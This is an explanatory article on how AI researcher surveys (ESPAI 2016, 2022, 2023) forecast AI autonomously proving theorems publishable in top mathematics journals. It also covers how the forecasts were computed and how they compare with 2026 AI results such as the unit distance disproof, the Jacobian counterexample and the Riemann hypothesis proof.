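# The AI researcher survey forecast for AI proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals

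## The survey question and how the forecast was computed

A sample of machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that within about 43 years AI would be able to prove, routinely and on its own, theorems publishable in top mathematics journals (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). A larger sample surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of this within 22 years (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

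Both numbers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace and changing teams of co-authors sent out in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Most of the questions stayed the same. The survey covers the arrival of human-level AI, its likely effects on the world, and several dozen narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. One of those tasks, the theorem milestone, concerns mathematical research.

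In 2016 the team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. In 2022 the team invited a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences and got 738 responses (17%). In 2023 it recruited from six venues instead of two, offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and got responses from 2,778 people, 15% of the working addresses. The change of venues seems not to have mattered for this item. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared respondents from the old and new venues and found that their forecasts for the theorem milestone differed by less than a tenth of a year.

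Each forecast is based on far fewer people than these totals, because each respondent saw only a few of the tasks. Thirty-one people answered the theorem item in 2016, and each task in 2023 drew around 250 estimates. The respondents were AI researchers who knew how learning systems were progressing, but most were presumably not experts in what a referee at a top mathematics journal looks for.

### What the milestone requires

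Respondents in all three waves read the same description of the task. AI would have to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously", and they would have to be "publishable in top mathematics journals today". A last clause adds that the AI must also come up with the theorems itself. The questionnaire for the second wave, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), gives examples or background notes for several other tasks but doesn't explain any of these words, so each respondent had to interpret the wording.

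The word "routinely" means that one theorem, however famous, would not be enough. The organisers did not specify a rate, so it is unclear whether a good result every month would qualify or whether the system should succeed on most of its attempts. The natural reading is that theorems of this standard should be ordinary output for the system.

The word "autonomously" leaves unclear how much a person may do beyond starting the system, such as choosing the field, discarding failed attempts, checking the argument or writing the paper. Another ESPAI milestone, which the team added in 2023, is stricter on this point. The AI receives a list of long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to solve one "without more input from humans".

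The theorem milestone requires the AI to come up with theorems itself, without even a list of problems. Mathematicians spend a good deal of their effort deciding what is worth proving, and a system that proved every conjecture people gave it but never came up with one would fail the milestone's last clause. ESPAI's third mathematical item, the Putnam milestone, by contrast, requires the AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest in which every question already has a known answer.

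The standard is "publishable", which is weaker than "published". A theorem meets it if it would be good enough for a top journal, regardless of whether an editor accepts it or the journal allows machine authors. "Today" fixes the standard at the date of the survey (2016, 2022 or 2023). If machines later make some kinds of theorem easy to prove and editors raise their standards in response, the forecast is unaffected.

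That bar is high. Journals such as the *Annals of Mathematics* and *Inventiones Mathematicae* require a result to be new, correct and important, and they reject many papers in which nobody suspects an error. Importance is a matter of expert opinion. It depends on whether the theorem settles something that people in the field cared about or introduces a method that others will use. Referees disagree about this, so it can be unclear whether a theorem is publishable even when its proof is clearly correct.

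A computer can check the correctness of a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean where every step must follow by fixed rules from the axioms or from results already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Ordinary journal proofs skip whatever an expert reader can fill in, and referees sometimes miss a gap. Even after Lean accepts a proof, people must confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind, because one careless definition can turn a deep claim into a trivial one. They must also judge whether the theorem is worth having. A formal proof would remove most doubts about correctness but not about novelty or importance, and ESPAI's wording doesn't require one.

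Respondents estimated when each task in the survey would become "feasible". In ESPAI, a task is feasible if a lab as well resourced as any in the field could complete it in under a year after deciding to try. Respondents were asked to ignore whether any lab would try. A milestone can therefore be feasible for up to a year before anyone demonstrates it, or longer if no lab tries. When the forecast is compared with events, a public demonstration means that the milestone had become feasible by some earlier date, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is not yet feasible.

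### From three answers to one year

Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers for a task, each consisting of a probability and a time. Half were asked in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task would be feasible (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half were asked how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the fixed-years framing). In principle, both sets of answers are points on the same curve, which shows the respondent's probability that the task will be feasible by each future date.

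The team then drew the rest of the curve. They used the gamma distribution, a flexible family with two adjustable numbers, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$. For respondent $j$, the probability that the milestone is feasible within $t$ years of the survey is

$$F_j(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k_j)}\int_0^{t/\theta_j}x^{k_j-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

where $\Gamma(k_j)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1. A computer picks the $k_j$ and $\theta_j$ that bring the curve closest to the three answers, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared gaps in probability. Two assumptions come in with this choice. Every curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, and every curve climbs to 100% in the end, even though some respondents may think the thing will never happen.

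The next step is to average the curves. At each future date the team took the mean of all $n$ respondents' probabilities:

$$\bar F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}F_j(t)$$

This is the aggregate forecast, and the 50% year is the date when it reaches one half. The 43-year and 22-year figures are both 50% years, not the mean or median of the dates that respondents named.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose there are only two respondents, and both have exponential curves, which are gamma curves with shape 1. The optimist's curve, $1-2^{-t/10}$, reaches 50% after 10 years, and the sceptic's curve, $1-2^{-t/100}$, reaches 50% after 100 years.

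| Years after the survey | Optimist | Sceptic | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | over 99% | 50% | 75% |
| 232 | over 99% | 80% | 90% |

The aggregate, which matches neither respondent's forecast, reaches 50% after 26 years rather than 55, the average of 10 and 100. By year 26 the optimist is nearly sure that the milestone has been reached, and the sceptic, who gives it even odds only after 100 years, already gives it a 16% chance. The optimist's forecast reaches 90% after 33 years, but the aggregate takes 232 years because only the sceptic's slowly rising probability can still raise it. The middle of an aggregate forecast therefore leans towards the people who expect the milestone soon, and its upper end towards those who expect it late.

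Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity", and in 2023 the team recorded such answers as 100,000,000 years. Someone who answers that way throughout adds almost nothing to the average probability at any date of interest. If a tenth of a sample did so, the average among the rest would have to reach about 56% before the overall average reached 50%. The team also discarded answers in which the probability fell over time. When someone had evidently typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, the team subtracted the year of the survey.

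### How much the method matters

The two framings should give the same curve, but they do not. The clearest figures come from a different ESPAI question, about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing predicted a 50% chance of this within 17 years, while those given the fixed-years framing predicted it within 34. Pooling all respondents gave 24 years.

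Grace and colleagues saw this framing effect in all their prediction questions in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate survey from 2019 in which the fixed-probabilities framing made forecasts of human-level AI 57% shorter. The cause is unclear. Respondents who must give a probability for the next 10 years may find it easy to choose a small one, while those who must name a year for even odds may seldom choose a very distant one. Nobody knows which framing gives more accurate forecasts, so the team weights them equally. This is reasonable, but it means that the 50% year for the theorem milestone combines two sets of answers that may have been far apart. Grace and colleagues count the framing effect as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

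The later steps of the computation introduce less error than one might expect. Tom Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 data with different choices at each stage. He found that the gamma curves often fit poorly. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two of a respondent's three points but generally not all three, and the fitting procedure tended to match two well and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, where the fitted curve was at 99.98%. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Yet when he replaced the gamma curves with curves that pass exactly through all three points, the aggregate barely changed.

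When Adamczewski took the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date instead of the mean, the aggregate curve became noticeably steeper, with low probabilities reached later and high ones sooner. This is to be expected from the invented example, where a single optimist raised the early part of the mean curve and a single sceptic held down the late part. He was not at all confident that the median is the better choice, and he considers the mean reasonable.

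The 50% year, however, was very similar either way. Zhang and colleagues found the same in their 2019 data, where a median-based method also gave a steeper curve but barely changed the 50% year. Neither reanalysis covered the theorem milestone; Adamczewski's covered the questions about human-level AI and a handful of occupations. But his reanalysis involved the same respondents and procedure as the theorem forecast, so a different averaging method would probably change the theorem milestone's 10% and 90% years while leaving its 50% year about the same.

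Adamczewski would rather people not quote a 50% year by itself, because the respondents disagreed too much. On his pooled measure of when AI could take over all human tasks or occupations, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

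## The predictions of 2016, 2022 and 2023

In the 2016 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals by about 2059. By the 2023 survey, that date had moved up to about 2045.

| Wave | Estimates for this item | 50% year, aggregate forecast | Median respondent's date for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 31 | 43.4 years (about 2059) | 50 years (2066) |
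| 2022 | not reported | on a chart, without a number | 15 years (2037) |
| 2023 | around 250 | 22 years (about 2045) | not reported |

The last column explains why some accounts give 2066 as the 2016 forecast. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), which compares ESPAI's forecasts with what AI had since achieved, lists 2066, the median of the dates respondents gave for even odds. Patrick Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) reports the same median as 50 years. A few optimists can make the aggregate earlier than the median.

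The plain median can also be lower than the aggregate. On the question about human-level AI, meaning machines that can do every task, the 2016 aggregate was 45 years, while AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives a plain median of 40 years. That median comes only from the fixed-probabilities framing, which tends to produce earlier dates.

Levermore's figure of 50 years also comes only from the fixed-probabilities framing. If half of the 31 people who answered the theorem question got that framing, the 2066 date is the median of about 15 answers.

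The same respondents' median answer was 10 years (2026) for a 10% chance and 90 years (2106) for a 90% chance, so a typical respondent in 2016 considered arrival by 2026 unlikely but quite possible. The three medians (10, 50 and 90 years) match the three percentages in the question, which happens for none of the other 31 tasks. This may be a coincidence, since people like round numbers, but it suggests rough guesses rather than careful estimates.

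### When the forecast moved

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the aggregate forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The release of ChatGPT is the most obvious explanation for the change. AI Impacts collected the 2022 answers between 12 June and 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next survey followed in October 2023. The forecast for the theorem milestone, however, seems to have hardly moved.

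The best evidence is a significance test in the 2025 journal version of the survey paper. Grace and colleagues compared the two waves' dates for even odds under the fixed-probabilities framing, using trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers at both ends. For the theorem milestone, the trimmed means differed by 0.08 years, or about a month (p = 0.99). The 95% interval runs from 7.36 years in one direction to 7.20 in the other, so the test can't exclude a moderate shift. The same test did detect larger shifts for other milestones, with drops of 12.5 years for human-level AI and 6 years for writing a bestseller.

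This test covers only one framing, but the combined forecasts support the same conclusion. Grace and colleagues plotted the 2022 and 2023 aggregates, sorted by how far each had dropped. Of the five long-range milestones that respondents saw in both years, the theorem milestone dropped the least, if it dropped at all. The 2022 aggregate was therefore probably not far from 22 years, which would mean that most of the fall from 43 years happened before ChatGPT.

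The medians agree. Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 medians for all 32 tasks and found that a typical predicted date had slipped three years later. Three tasks went strongly the other way:

| Task | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems | 50 years | 15 years |
| Putnam competition | 35 years | 5 years |
| Bestselling novel or story | 30 years | 10 years |

These three tasks also had the most distant dates in 2016, so their dates could move earlier by the most years. For the bestseller, some of the change had come by 2019. The 2016 aggregate forecast gave even odds within 33 years, or by 2049. Zhang and colleagues found even odds by 2034 in the 2019 survey, and suggest that advances in language processing may have been the reason. The comparison is loose because the 2019 survey reworded many of the questions.

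The 2016 sample was so small that it is hard to tell how much of the fall in the theorem forecast was real. With fifteen answers, the usual 95% range for a median runs from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest, and when respondents disagree as much as these did, that range can cover decades. A different 31 researchers might also have given a noticeably different aggregate. But the Putnam forecast fell as well, and it came from 45 people, few of whom can have also answered the theorem question. Two such large drops are unlikely to be pure chance. AI researchers probably became more optimistic about mathematics between 2016 and 2022, though perhaps by less than the published forecasts did.

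### The Putnam competition

In 2016 the aggregate forecast for the Putnam milestone was 33.8 years, or about 2050. By 2023 it was under ten years. Grace and colleagues list the six tasks that respondents expected to take longer than that, and the Putnam is not among them.

AI met the milestone in late 2025. In November the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. That paper had been public for almost a year, so the model might have seen solutions in training. In December the company Axiom Math ran its system on the new 2025 paper and obtained formal proofs for all twelve problems. Some of the proofs came after the contestants' time was up, but the milestone's wording sets no time limit.

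The 2016 aggregate forecast was therefore about 25 years too late. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent gave 15 years for a 10% chance, 35 years for a 50% chance and 55 years for a 90% chance. AI reached the standard about five years before that respondent's date for a 10% chance. The 2022 median of five years, or 2027, was much closer.

In 2016, the median respondents gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at research mathematics by 2026 but a 10% chance of succeeding at the Putnam only by 2031, although the contest ought to be the easier task. Hardly anyone answered both questions, so few individuals can have contradicted themselves, but the group had no settled view of how much harder research was than a contest.

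### The unsolved-problem milestone and human-level AI

The 2023 survey was the first to include the unsolved-problem milestone. Respondents' aggregate forecast for it was 27 years, or 2050, compared with 22 years for the theorem milestone and 24 years for human-level AI.

The two forecasts are, strictly speaking, compatible, though their order looks wrong. Machines that did every task better than people would presumably also do mathematics better than any mathematician, so one might expect them to have solved a famous open problem by then. But the problems on such a list are there because no human has solved them, so a machine could be better than every living mathematician and still solve none of them.

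In practice, a long delay seems unlikely. The milestone requires solving only one problem from a list, and human mathematicians occasionally settle a famous old problem. If machines were better at this than people and cheaper, a lab could run thousands at once.

A gap of three years is nonetheless too small to mean much, since the two framings of the human-level question alone produced answers 17 years apart. Grace's team also told respondents to assume, for that question but not for the individual tasks, that science would continue without major disruption. This may have made human-level AI look nearer.

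The survey has worse inconsistencies elsewhere, also involving the question about human-level AI. In 2023 the aggregate forecast was that machines would replace surgeons later than they would be able to do every task, although surgery is one of those tasks. The forecast date for automating all occupations was 2116, almost 70 years after human-level AI. AI Impacts had already pointed out a similar conflict in the 2016 answers. The mismatch with the unsolved-problem milestone is therefore more likely to come from the answers about human-level AI than from those about mathematics.

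The 2016 and 2023 theorem forecasts pass a simpler consistency test. Human-level AI must be able to prove theorems, so the predicted date for the theorem milestone should not be later than the date for human-level AI. It was slightly earlier in both 2016 (43 years against 45) and 2023 (22 against 24). Respondents apparently thought research mathematics would be one of the last things machines learned.

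*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a more optimistic forecast for a similar event. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, whereas ESPAI respondents in 2023 did not reach even odds until 2050. The two events differ in ways that partly offset each other. The panel's question counts assistance to human mathematicians, which ESPAI's wording excludes, but it covers only the Millennium Prize problems, while ESPAI's list may include other long-standing ones. The difference of ten years or more suggests that experts' expectations had moved earlier again by 2025, but it doesn't measure the size of the shift.

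### How the 2016 forecasts scored

Levermore, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, was one of the first to check the 2016 forecasts against events. In February 2023 he judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of the 32 tasks. He estimated from the median answers that respondents had expected about 9 by then.

Levermore then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The median respondent scored 0.21. The score rose to 0.26 when he multiplied every predicted time by 1.5, to 0.29 when he divided every time by 1.5, and to 0.31 when he shuffled the dates among the tasks at random. He concluded that the respondents had predicted the overall pace of progress fairly well and,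 to a lesser degree, which areas would move fastest.

Levermore's results are very weak evidence about the accuracy of the mathematics forecasts. He judged that AI had met neither the theorem milestone nor the Putnam milestone. The median respondent had given four tasks, including these two, less than a 10% chance by then. He rounded such chances up to 10%, so each added a squared error of only 0.01 before averaging. Almost anyone would have got these two right in 2023. Under his method, the Putnam forecast would still count as 10% at the end of 2025, but the squared error would be 0.81 because the milestone would count as met. Levermore warned that accuracy on near-term milestones might not carry over to distant ones.

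Alexander at first called the overall 2016 forecast "just right", since by his count six milestones had arrived earlier than the median date and six later. He changed his mind when he looked at the 2022 wave. Nine milestones had by then been reached or were about to be, and the respondents had predicted later dates for all nine. For eight of the nine, they had given less than a 10% chance of reaching the milestone so early. Some of the milestones had already been reached before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected AI to play well enough to win that tournament in 2027.

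His explanation is that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task: about three for something easy, five to ten for something harder and perhaps fifty for something very hard. People who answer like this will give the same number whatever year they are asked. This happened to produce good dates for many tasks in 2016 but bad ones in 2022.

Alexander says almost nothing about mathematics. He marks both milestones as not yet reached, and both are outliers in his tables. His explanation also fits them poorly, because respondents who habitually placed research mathematics fifty years away would have said fifty again in 2022, when the median was fifteen. Either researchers had changed their minds about mathematics, or the small 2016 sample was unusually pessimistic.

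### Neither forecasters nor mathematicians

An objection to all these numbers is that answering the question requires expertise in both forecasting and mathematics, and the respondents were not chosen for either.

In 2017 Grace and colleagues acknowledged a long-running study in which political experts predicted events worse than crude statistical extrapolation did, but they gave three reasons to expect better from AI researchers. Progress in many technologies is fairly regular over long periods even when individual breakthroughs are not, the average of many people's forecasts is usually better than a random individual's, and people could soon check the respondents' reliability against the near-term milestones. Their 2025 paper was more cautious. It said that respondents disagreed so widely that few of them could be close to the truth, and it recommended combining such surveys with other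 evidence, such as trends in computing and the judgments of skilled forecasters. Grace and colleagues still hold that AI researchers are among the people best placed to guess, because they know the technology.

This is a reasonable defence of asking AI researchers when a machine will fold laundry, since everyone knows what folded laundry looks like. It is weaker for the theorem milestone, where respondents also had to know how good a theorem must be to get into the *Annals of Mathematics*. Respondents who didn't know could have predicted too late a date if they thought research mathematics was pure genius, or too early a date if they thought it was like a longer Putnam problem.

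It is also unclear whether mathematicians would have done better. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Litt bet that by 2030 AI working autonomously, at a cost comparable to a human expert's, would not be able to write papers he judged as good as the best few published in 2025. He offered three-to-one odds, which makes sense only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25%.

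Litt's standard is higher than ESPAI's, because top journals publish many papers that are not among the best few of the year, and ESPAI's wording does not mention cost. Litt also knew the field's standards far better than most ESPAI respondents, and had seen over a year more of progress than even the 2023 respondents. In February 2026, less than a year after making the bet, he wrote that he expected to lose it.

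## Whether AI has proved theorems of top-journal standard on its own

In May 2026, three months after Litt wrote that he expected to lose his bet, OpenAI asked him to check a proof by one of its unreleased models. The model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about points in the plane. Litt and eight other mathematicians confirmed the result and wrote a simplified version with their comments. Two of them said they would have accepted it for a leading journal without hesitation.

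That disproof is the clearest case of AI meeting both conditions, "autonomously" and "publishable in top mathematics journals". AI has since helped to settle more famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, but in those cases either people helped more or it is less clear who did what.

### Degrees of autonomy

ESPAI doesn't specify how much human help is compatible with "autonomously". Choosing the problem falls under the milestone's last clause, on generating the theorems. Checking a finished proof doesn't make it less the AI's own work, unless the checker finds a mistake and sends it back. Suggesting an approach reduces the AI's autonomy most, because finding the right approach is often most of the work in research.

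Google DeepMind's 2026 paper on Aletheia, its AI system for mathematical research, sorts results into three levels of autonomy: primarily human, human–AI collaboration and essentially autonomous. The paper grades importance separately, since an AI can prove a trivial theorem entirely by itself. The essentially autonomous level seems the right test for ESPAI's clause. On this reading, a person may state the problem and check or polish the result, but the AI has to find the ideas and the proof.

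### The unit distance conjecture

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs. For example, 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, so a point well inside a large grid has 16 other grid points at distance $\sqrt{65}$, and the grid can be shrunk to make that distance 1. Using better choices than 65, Erdős got about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c$. This count grows only slightly faster than $n$. He conjectured that, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, no arrangement has more than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such pairs once $n$ is large enough.

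OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture by showing that, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, there are arbitrarily large $n$ for which some set of $n$ points in the plane has at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances. The proof replaces the whole numbers used in Erdős's grid with a sequence of larger and larger number systems, called number fields. Each gives a lattice, a regular array of points with $f$ complex coordinates. The construction takes the lattice points inside a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each, which gives a point in the plane. If the difference between two lattice points has absolute value 1 in every coordinate, the corresponding points in the plane are one unit apart.

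The number fields must therefore supply a great many such elements. The model obtained them from class field towers, a tool of algebraic number theory from the 1960s. The set then has at most $A^f$ points, and twice the number of unit distances, $2\nu$, is at least $B^f$, where $A$ and $B$ are constants and $B$ is larger than $A$. It follows that

$$\frac{\log 2\nu}{\log n}\;\ge\;\frac{\log B}{\log A}\;>\;1$$

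however large $f$ becomes. In the version by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, the exponent exceeds 1 by about $6\times10^{-38}$. That is absurdly small, but Erdős's conjecture ruled out any fixed excess.

People gave the model the problem. According to Alon and colleagues, the model then generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. The original proof was already valid, but the outside mathematicians checked and simplified it. Will Sawin, for example, saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used many. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine, called the problem the first famous open one that AI had solved without human intervention once it had the question. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he later wrote that nobody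 had credited a human with the solution and that nobody should.

The outside experts had seen only an edited version of the model's reasoning, not its original output, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. They can vouch for the proof, but they rely on OpenAI's account of how it came about. If that account is right, the result is essentially autonomous.

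Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* and the journal had asked him for a quick opinion, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation." He thought no earlier AI proof had come close. He admitted that he didn't know enough algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail, so his opinion is mainly about the importance of the result. Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried and failed to build a counterexample, would have accepted it for any journal. Tsimerman announced in July that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, but Gowers reached the same verdict.

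Some of their colleagues were less impressed by the result's difficulty. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, was very surprised by the news, but a little less so when he learned that the model had found a counterexample. He noted that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Melanie Matchett Wood believed the same group of experts would have found the counterexample with a similar amount of work if anyone had thought to assemble them to look for it.

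Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and the second would be to generalise the best known construction. Sawin offered a third, to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. An expert would probably need more hints than these, but Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short. He thought Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof on a related Erdős problem would need a longer list.

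These are fair points about how hard the proof was to find, but journals also publish short, clever solutions to famous problems. Litt compares this one to Hao Huang's few-page proof of the sensitivity conjecture, which the *Annals* published in 2019. Wood found that the AI's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work, so a referee would have had to send it back for that one repair.

### The Jacobian conjecture

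The next famous problem to be settled was the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939. In three dimensions, it concerns maps that send each point $(x,y,z)$ to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in $x$, $y$ and $z$. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, one can undo the map within a small enough neighbourhood of any point. Keller conjectured that one could then undo it everywhere at once with another polynomial map. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, a post on Terence Tao's blog, sums this up as the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility.

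On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced on X that he had found a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his post. His map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. The counterexample extends to every higher dimension but doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.

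Checking this takes little more than algebra, since it only involves computing the determinant and substituting the three points. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*) that the result had passed a check in Lean by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it again in Isabelle/HOL, a different proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

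It is much less clear who found the map. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem to Alpöge. Ramos and colleagues record that the announcement credits Claude Fable with "work leading to the map". That phrase could describe a model that found the formula after one request, or one that an expert steered through many failed attempts. Alpöge could certainly have steered it, since according to Roytburg he had spent a decade applying algorithms to this kind of problem. He did not reply to her request for comment. The result therefore falls somewhere between collaboration and essential autonomy, and it is weak evidence that AI meets ESPAI's "autonomously" condition.

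The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is better evidence for the "publishable" part of the forecast. The mathematician Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and a counterexample to a conjecture that prominent would interest any journal. Mathew complained that one can check the formula but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why it works. A referee might also ask for an explanation, but mathematicians can supply it afterwards, as Tao soon began to do on his blog.

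### The Riemann hypothesis

In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It says that all the zeros of the zeta function, except some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed, and an equivalent statement is that the number of primes up to $x$ differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times $\sqrt{x}\log x$.

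In a short note posted on 20 November, Alpöge described how he and Claude divided the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the note at length. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and he guided the work to the right setting for them. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline starts on 6 October with a related result by OpenAI, so AI may have influenced his plan too.

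The proof is based on Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields by using polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing, so the proof imitates it with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed that, for a sum over primes up to $X$, the chain should have about $\sqrt X$ links. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

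This counts as a collaboration on DeepMind's scale, even if Claude did most of the work. Alpöge's account of his own part is easier to believe because his employer sells Claude and would presumably be happy for Claude to get more of the credit. Quanta Magazine also reported that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to need the expertise of its human guide.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, goes further and argues that current AI could not have done it alone, but one guided success doesn't show that. A few months earlier, a member of staff at Anthropic had given an unreleased version of Claude a much more open-ended request to take on the hypothesis. It failed to prove it, and only raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Even this had some human direction. According to the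 August paper, whose listed author is Claude (2026), Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. The failed attempt gives Marcus some support, but models were changing so quickly in 2026 that a failure in the summer is weak evidence about what they could do in November.

The Riemann proof therefore fails ESPAI's unsolved-problem milestone, which allows no further human input, although no problem fits the rest of the description better. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, may pass. An internal model proved that the equations can break down, which settled another Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians circulated rumours about where the proof had come from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Whether the result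 meets the milestone depends on whether the model chose its own line of attack or a person directed it there.

The unit distance result is a clearer case. The problem was 80 years old, and Bloom had listed it among the top ten Erdős problems a month before the model solved it. The problem is less famous than the Millennium Prize problems, but the survey gave those only as examples. If the result counts, AI reached in May 2026 a milestone that the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance of being reached by 2050.

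There is no serious doubt that the Riemann proof is correct. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, likely more than people had ever written in the language. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the checks that volunteers ran within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several independently written checkers then accepted every step. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false step.

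On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. It passed every University of Waterloo check reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

### Other new theorems, and an old one proved again

On 1 August OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten more major open problems. The company described several of them as of broad interest across mathematics, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Such theorems would probably be good enough for a top journal. As with the unit distance problem, though, OpenAI is the main source on how much its own model did alone.

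In August 2026, Anthropic set a team of Claude agents to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the agents finished in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean code beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The proof was one of the year's largest feats and about as autonomous as proof writing gets, but it doesn't meet the bar because the theorem was already known. Andrew Wiles had proved it in the 1990s, with Richard Taylor's help on the last gap, and the agents had decades of published mathematics to draw on.

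In July, Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. The Fermat project bears on this objection, since a proof checker rejects filler and within weeks the Fermat agents had completed a much longer argument. However, they had a known route to follow, while the Riemann proof was both long and new.

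### Publishable and published

A theorem can be publishable before any editor sees it. Leading mathematics journals often take a year or more to referee a paper, and most of these results were only months old in December 2026, so the fact that a journal has not yet accepted one of the 2026 theorems is very little evidence against its quality. Computer proofs can take longer. Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. The *Annals* published it in 2005, although the referees never managed to check the whole computation.

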